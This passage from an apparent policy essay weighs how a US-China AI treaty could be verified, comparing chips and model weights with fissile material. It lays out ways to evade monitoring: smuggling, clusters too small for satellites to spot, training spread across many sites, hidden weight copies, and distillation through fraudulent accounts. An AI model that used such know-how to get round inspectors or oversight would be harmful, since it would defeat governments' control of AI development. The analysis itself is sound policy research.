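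Huawei is far behind Nvidia commercially, but its output is still large enough to matter for a treaty. The growth rates above imply that the world adds roughly 25 to 30 million H100-equivalents a year. If Nvidia makes half of them and Huawei makes one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, Huawei adds about half a million. Those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days if they were gathered in one place. An agreement that monitored TSMC and ignored Chinese fabs would therefore be worthless. But the Chinese fabs are large industrial sites, and inspectors could monitor them in the same way if Beijing joined the agreement.

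### Smuggling

The United States tries to keep its best chips out of China, but smugglers get around the rules. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang had not previously acknowledged that smugglers were taking advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

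Jensen Huang defended Nvidia in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia has introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and Huang believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. But he also wrote that he had come to recognise that no company can stop smuggling alone. Senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

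Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on H100s at about $31,000 each, it would have bought around 100,000 of them. The servers may have contained other chips, and a gap in trade records isn't proof of smuggling. But this route alone could account for the low end of Scher and colleagues' range, so the range looks believable. One hundred thousand H100s are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

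Some companies may not need to smuggle chips. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A register of where each chip is would not show this unless it also recorded who was using the chip.

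An agreement might not leak as badly as today's export controls, which are an American policy that China never accepted and rely heavily on sellers to check their customers. Under deep mutual restraint, Chinese customs officers would be supposed to look for smuggled chips too. But that would help little if the Chinese government itself cheated. Smuggled chips would be ideal for cheating because their paperwork already gives a false owner or location, which would make them the hardest chips in China for American inspectors to trace.

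### Finding and counting the existing chips

The MIRI draft would first require owners to declare every cluster above its 16-chip limit. Authorities would compare the declarations with the sales records of chip designers and of server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues think even secret government projects probably bought their chips through some traceable channel. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records, visit sites and interview people who build or maintain data centers.

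Authorities would start with the largest clusters, monitoring everything above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, everything above 1,000 by day 10, and everything above 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years. This timetable is based on how long clusters of different sizes take to train a model. At full rated speed, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 100 need about 117 days, and 1,000 need about 12 days. Authorities would therefore reach most clusters at about the time those clusters could have completed a prohibited run.

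Big data centers could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to shared facilities but could still own them and use them for permitted work. Governments might also buy chips, including broken ones that could otherwise be repaired in secret.

Records of AI chips are easier to check than records of plutonium because most of the world's AI compute is new. At the growth rates above, chips sold in the previous two years would account for roughly 85 to 90% of it, so inspectors would mostly need recent invoices from a few large companies. To reconstruct a plutonium stockpile, inspectors have to rely on production records that go back to the 1940s.

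Using public records, Epoch could identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips. The other 4.5 million include the 1.12 million in China and chips held by smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't reassuring, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, although nothing suggests that one owner has them all.

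Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's public catalogue had located the buildings that hold just 15% of the chips, though it was meant to cover only large sites. To find the rest, inspectors would need physical clues, which are weaker at smaller sites.

Smaller AI data centers are harder to spot in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. An analyst would find that combination odd, since only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centers in satellite images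 that found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites, the test is better evidence that large sites can be detected than of exactly where detection fails.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data center from an office, but not from a cryptocurrency mine or some factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has filled it with chips. They are less worried about buried power lines, because satellites could see the digging.

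All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying very hard to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) mentions underwater data centers as a hard case. It proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design, so that a declared data center can't contain a secret room of undeclared chips, and asking suppliers of other specialised data center equipment for their records. But the best hope of finding a carefully hidden site may be an informer, as it was for Schelling's plutonium.

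The training limit determines how good inspectors have to be at finding small clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is hard to see from space, and it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP every month. If the limit were 10^26, the same cluster would need eight years to exceed it once. A violator who wanted to do so sooner would need a larger cluster, which satellites could probably find. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it permits more powerful models.

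### Is there anything to exclude?

An AI Frontiers essay argues that the nuclear analogy is flawed, partly because AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that some people can reliably keep from others. Nuclear export controls work like a cartel, which must control something others can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but the essay gives several reasons why they fall short. Smugglers already move them in large numbers. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make them, so the dominance of TSMC and ASML is temporary. Better algorithms can also partly make up for worse hardware.

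The essay overstates the contrast by describing nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, and the hard part is enriching it. Nuclear export controls have also been evaded. Sastry and colleagues note that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks, but they still regard nuclear controls as proof that governments can manage a sought-after technology globally, however imperfectly.

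Excluding a rival from a technology is also different from verifying what the rival does with it. AI Frontiers mostly discusses exclusion, whereas a pact between the United States and China would depend mainly on verification. Each country would need to know where the other's chips were and what they were being used for, but would not need to stop the other from having them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied this narrower problem and was cautiously optimistic, at least for rules on training with thousands of specialised chips.

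Baker's optimism comes from the record of nuclear inspections. The strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Governments had also accepted a good deal of intrusion. Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A rough calculation suggested that inspecting AI data centers would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. But this depended on first developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and on setting up a limited inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to, just as every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

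The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on the sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an AI agreement to fail first at hidden sites too, so the nuclear record supports Baker's view of declared data centers much more than it supports confidence about undeclared ones.

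Keeping chips from everyone outside the agreement still matters, and the concentrated supply chain gives the two powers an advantage in doing so, at least for now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use this control over supply to support an international inspectorate, and treats today's export controls as a way to keep that option open. AI Frontiers is right that the advantage won't last forever, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that export controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American parts. But an agreement that governed production in both the United States and China would remove much of that incentive, because China, the country trying hardest to replace TSMC, would have agreed to let inspectors into its fabs.

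### Old stocks and new production

New frontier chips look easier to control than new fissile material because they would have to come from a fab that everyone knows about. A country that wanted to rearm after nuclear abolition could try to build a small secret enrichment plant.

Existing stocks are harder to compare. Only nine countries have enough uninspected material for a bomb, whereas AI chips belong to many companies, universities and governments that bought them legally and use them every day. Small errors are dangerous in both cases. Missing one-thousandth of the world's plutonium would mean missing 550 kilograms, enough for about 69 bombs. One-thousandth of the world's AI compute is 44,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP about every two months. The plutonium could be made into weapons sooner, though, and with much less visible activity, since the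 hidden chips would have to run for two months on more than 50 megawatts of power.

AI chips in constant use also wear out much faster than plutonium decays. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock stays dangerous for generations. If one in ten chips failed each year and a cheater could not buy replacements, only about a third of a hidden cluster would be left after a decade. Good control of new production would therefore gradually reduce the danger from old stocks of chips, but not of plutonium. The cheater could slow this by leaving the chips switched off until they were needed, though today's frontier chips are too new for anyone to know how well they would keep.

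The MIRI draft wouldn't get the full benefit of this decay, because existing AI services would need replacement chips. The fabs would have to stay open, and inspectors would have to track their output for as long as the agreement lasted.

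## Does restraint get harder to keep as AI technology improves?

Better designs have reduced the amount of fissile material a bomb needs since 1945, but sustaining the chain reaction still takes a minimum amount. The compute needed for a given AI capability has no known minimum, and it falls every year as developers find better methods and data. A limit on training compute that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach today may not do so in a few years, even if everyone obeys it.

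If a capability needs C0 FLOP today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. If that requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^24 after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same hundredfold drop takes about 11 years. After that drop, a job that once took 100,000 H100s a month would take 1,000 H100s a month, and 1,000 H100s fit in a building that would probably not be noticed in satellite images.

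Chips get cheaper as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If g is 3, the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall nearly fourfold each year.

### How fast do methods improve?

To estimate g, researchers need the release date, training compute and capability of many models. Some pick a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through those models. Others use all the models to estimate statistically how capability relates to compute and release date.

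In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes g a little under 3. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and gets about 9 for the models with the most efficient methods, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the record-setting models and gets 60. In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10, with an 80% chance that g is between 2 and 50.

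Ho acknowledges that the data are weak. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a few years, so some of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models. One implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. His 2024 estimate falsely assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. A critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. No estimate fully captures improvements in post-training.

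*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that methods specific to one developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The same FLOP limit would therefore let some developers build far more capable models than others, and a leak of the most efficient developer's methods could quickly raise everyone else's efficiency.

How fast the compute needed for a capability falls probably also depends on whether anyone has reached that capability before. *Secret Sauce* found that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covered, while progress at the frontier came mainly from bigger training runs. Latecomers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept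 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a teacher, so it can't produce a capability that no model has yet. The highest estimates of g are therefore most relevant to an agreement that rolls AI back below a level it has already reached. If the agreement bars something nobody has built, the compute needed for it probably falls more slowly.

### Would a cap on training slow the improvement?

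In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed, rather than relying on the historical record. The biggest difference came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

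They then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to the transformer improves efficiency 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data adds a factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at any scale add only a factor of 2.6 in total, or about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 50 years.

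If these results hold for today's methods, a cap on training would slow g considerably. Developers would lose the gains that some methods produce only in large runs. They would also struggle to discover more such methods, because these can look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

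But their largest network had 29 million adjustable numbers, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another doubt by suggesting that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

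Better data also helps small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined the model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Their largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI draft's limit. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. With both combined, efficiency grew by an average factor of 1.57 a year. No realistic cap on training would have prevented any of these gains.

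| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, record-setting models | 60 | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1 | 6.2 years |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small runs only | 1.57 | 10 years |

A cap would probably slow g without stopping it. A reasonable guess for g under a strict cap is about 1.5, but this rests on small experiments that cover only pre-training.

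AI itself could push the rate of progress back up. Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up AI research much, but developers have released much stronger ones since. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that models able to automate AI research could improve methods rapidly just by running, without a large training run that inspectors could notice. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a roughly sevenfold gain, or two years of ordinary progress at once, and the next such jump might come with little warning.

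### Training spread over many small sites

Falling compute needs are more worrying because not every large run has to take place in one big building anymore. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of data and combine their results after every batch, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary internet links would take 5,000 years. Newer techniques need much less communication between sites, and several groups have trained sizeable models over the internet.

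*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, 2026) describes what was then the largest globally distributed pre-training run. More than 70 participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words), according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for the run. That is half the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training and about 50 times its threshold for requiring approval. The model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

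Developers of decentralised training are working on larger models and better techniques. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports an early run on a model with 100 billion parameters, at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center. Google DeepMind (2026) has published a technique that works at internet speeds and can mix different generations of chips. *Covenant-72B* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the compute behind decentralised training is growing 20-fold a year. At that rate, such runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in under two years, though growth from such a small base may not last.

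These projects are public. A secret one would be illegal under the MIRI draft, but inspectors would still have to detect it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports on a simulation of this threat that led to an amendment to the draft. The amendment adds a requirement that owners register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the operator to use five times as many sites.

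Detection would then rely mainly on people and records. The initial search for chips would leave few unaccounted for. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could become an informer. The treaty would offer informers rewards and protection. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there that led to the others. MIRI concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret.

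That conclusion is convincing for a frontier-scale run with today's methods, but it depends on the number of sites, which falls as efficiency improves. If a run needs 20,000 sites today and g is 3, it would need about 250 in four years. A government could probably staff 250 sites with people it trusted. If g is 1.5, the run would still need about 4,000 sites.

### Chips that accumulate during a halt

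During a halt, companies might keep buying chips to serve customers. If the halt collapsed, they could use all those chips for training at once. Researchers call this potential for a sudden leap an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models of what would happen when training resumed.

In the first model, a developer that resumes training catches up with the underlying curve of progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After a three-year halt, a developer would jump to a run 125 times as large as its last one, and the halt would have achieved only a delay. In the second model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. The developer's next run, a year after resuming, would be five times as large as its last one, and its models would stay three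 years behind where they would have been without the halt.

AI Impacts expects that developers would catch up only partly after a halt. They learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so skipping several sizes would probably waste some of the compute. A halt also deprives them of the revenue, investment and staff that each new model attracts. But they would probably catch up somewhat, since many of the chips and some better methods would already exist.

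The size of the leap depends heavily on chip production. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year through a three-year halt, it would be about 16 times as large at the end. If each FLOP also achieved 1.5 times as much each year (g = 1.5), the combined gain would be about 53-fold. With a constant stock of chips, the gain would be only about 3.4-fold. The MIRI draft therefore lets its Executive Council cap annual chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest expansion.

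### Enrichment has become smaller and cheaper too

Nuclear technology has also improved in ways that make cheating easier. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge by forcing gas through porous barriers in one of the largest buildings in the world. Centrifuges do the same work with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity, and Iran put a centrifuge plant inside a mountain. Laser enrichment, which worried Perkovich and Acton, could make plants smaller still. A country that builds more centrifuges to fuel its power stations could also make bomb material faster, which is a nuclear form of overhang.

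The nuclear changes have been slower, though. A fiftyfold saving over the roughly three decades before centrifuges came into commercial use averages about 14% a year, less than any rate in the table above. The changes also didn't affect what counts as a violation. An inspector who finds 25 kilograms of uranium-235 missing has found roughly a bomb's worth, however efficiently someone enriched it. An AI inspector who confirms that nobody has exceeded 10^24 FLOP learns less each year about what people could have built.

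### Could the limits come down over time?

The MIRI draft provides for lowering the training limits as methods improve. The head of its technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. Inspectors would also learn about new methods by watching the medium-sized runs that the draft allows.

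The limits start low partly to leave room for progress. If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP when the agreement begins, a limit of 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin. If the compute needed then falls to a third each year (g = 3), the Council would have to cut the limit at the same rate to keep that margin. After a little over four years, training above 10^22 FLOP would be illegal, and if the approval threshold also fell at that rate, runs above 10^20 would need permission. A single gaming computer can do that much computation in about a week, so the rules would apply to students and hobbyists.

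The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink as well. At the same rate, it would fall from sixteen H100s to about one-fifth of an H100 after four years, roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible at around that point and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

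Concern about overhang, however, favors a ceiling that rises gradually, which AI Impacts suggests so that the end of a policy doesn't release years of progress at once. A rising ceiling suits an agreement meant to slow AI down for a while, but an agreement meant to keep a capability out of reach for decades needs a falling one, and would have to limit chip production to contain the overhang.

Lowering the limits can only compensate for better methods, so an agreement would last longer if methods improved more slowly. If a cap on training and the draft's restrictions on research together reduced g from 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold cushion would last 11 years instead of four before the Council had to lower any limits.

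## Can a trained AI model be eliminated for good?

Technicians can take a nuclear warhead apart while inspectors watch. The inspectors can weigh the fissile material, measure its radiation, seal it in a container and return later to check that it is still there. Governments can also dilute highly enriched uranium, so that anyone who wanted a bomb would have to enrich it again. Mixing one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium with about 23 kilograms of natural uranium lowers the share of uranium-235 to around 4.5%, which suits a power station. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly 20,000 warheads' worth, and sold it as fuel for American reactors. Plutonium is harder to dispose of because chemists can separate it from whatever it is mixed with, but governments can still store it under seal.

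A trained AI model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold two terabytes, and a 10-gigabit data-center connection can transfer that much in about half an hour.

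### Erasing one copy and erasing every copy

Inspectors could confirm that a company had erased a particular copy of a model. They would first check that they had the right file, for example by running it on test questions and comparing its answers with those from the company's public version of the model. Then they would watch technicians overwrite or shred the drive.

Inspectors could not confirm that no other copy of the model existed. Each group of chips that serves customers holds a copy in its memory, cloud partners may have copies on their own machines, and engineers keep backups. Inspectors could work through a list of these copies, but they would have no way to know that the list was complete.

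Nuclear inspectors can check a country's records of fissile material. The amount produced, minus the amount used, should equal the amount that remains, and a shortfall is a warning. Copying a model's files leaves the originals intact, so a hidden copy creates no shortfall. Although a company can prove that it has a model by running it, it can't prove that it has no copies left.

Schelling's hidden plutonium poses the same problem in a milder form. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for about one bomb, but a state that hides one copy of a model can make as many more as it has drives to hold them. Hidden plutonium might be given away by its guards or by bomb-builders keeping in practice. A memory card in a safe needs no guards, and the people who could load and run the model would probably get their practice from daily work with models that the agreement allowed. An informer might still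 reveal the hidden copy, but one engineer can make a copy without anyone else knowing.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, mostly avoids this problem by leaving existing models in service. It would station inspectors at medium-sized training runs but, to limit copying, forbid them to take away data or storage devices. The treaty's technical body could still demand the finished model, which would give spies another place to steal it from.

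### What a hidden copy can do

A hidden copy is useless without hardware to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so at one byte per parameter Kimi K3 needs at least 35 of them just to hold its weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the number to 18 but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Either set of chips has more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes that an owner could keep unregistered under MIRI's amended draft. Someone could run the model from a server's ordinary memory instead, but much more slowly. One group of chips can also handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a government that wanted its hidden model to do the work of a large research staff would need a data center, which inspectors would have some chance of finding.

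Some harmful uses need far less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long attempt costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got just as far. Neither cost would deter a criminal, let alone a government. GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

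A saved copy of a model does not improve unless its owner trains it further, and the only other way to get a stronger model is to train a successor. Stolen weights now lose value quickly because better models appear every few months. After a rollback, no better models would appear, so a hidden copy could remain the most capable model in the world for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Models that anyone can download

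Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people download them onto private machines around the world, and no government can recall them. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible, since users can also remove the safeguards. A rollback therefore couldn't reduce the capabilities available to people below those of the best open-weight model, though governments could reduce that model's use by banning companies from selling access to it.

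The height of that floor depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's test scores and finding how long ago a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applied its own combined measure to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, as described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 tests, comparing those with public questions to those with secret ones.

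| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
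| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The best overall estimate of how far open models lag is Epoch AI's four months, which it compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This may somewhat understate the lag, since open models do worse on secret tests, possibly because public test questions end up in training data. For an agreement concerned with dangerous abilities, the lag of six or seven months in cyber skills is probably a better guide. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed.

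Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest leading open model, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model scored 55 in October on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the frontier. By December 4, however, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). An agreement signed that day would still have left a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro available.

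People can also make a published model more capable by training it further. Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, released about three months later. The newer model is much better at long coding tasks. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed their limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They concluded that nobody could stop people from using the published ones but that governments could prevent large modifications, so the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. That ban is easier to evade than the ban on new models because sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed could reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, although the largest models wouldn't fit on so few chips.

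### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer acquire part of a model's ability without getting its weights. The developer only has to send the model (the teacher) many questions, record the answers, and train its own model (the student) on them. The student learns from worked examples of good code or reasoning, which would otherwise take much longer and cost much more to produce. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

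American companies say competitors distill their models anyway. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account, reporting that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

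| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced data for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic blocked an account, another replaced it.

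Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. But it gives specific figures and explains how it traced the accounts, partly through payment methods and technical records that pointed to particular employees.

Later accusations have been more contested. In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly replied that there was no evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's performance to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).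 Distillation clearly happens, but outsiders can't tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it.

Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, according to CAISI (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse to write attack code for ordinary customers, which leaves few answers for a student model to learn from.

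Deleting a teacher in a rollback would stop anyone from asking it new questions, but the recorded answers would survive. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 130 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. Training a student on all of it, with 100 billion parameters in use for each token, would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That would require approval under the MIRI draft but is only a fifth of the draft's limit on further training.

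### How well do companies guard their weights?

If someone has already stolen a copy of a model, its developer can erase every copy it knows about and the model will still exist. The developer may not know about the theft, because the thief leaves the original in place.

The RAND Corporation's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defined the five security levels usually used to judge how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Companies don't publish their levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were completing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts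 of level 4. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, so companies have only recently had a detailed description of what that level would require.

If that guess is roughly right, a determined Chinese or American intelligence agency could probably steal a leading model from the other country. Neither government could then trust that a mutual deletion was complete. Washington might watch Chinese companies erase all their models and still wonder whether Beijing had a stolen copy of an American one. Beijing would have the same worry about stolen Chinese models, and would also suspect that American companies had kept backups.

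Better security before an agreement would make claims of deletion more believable. A company that kept its weights on a few isolated machines and logged every access could give inspectors a short and fairly credible list of copies. But tight security would also help a government that meant to cheat, because fewer employees would know what had happened to the weights.

### Should an agreement destroy the best models?

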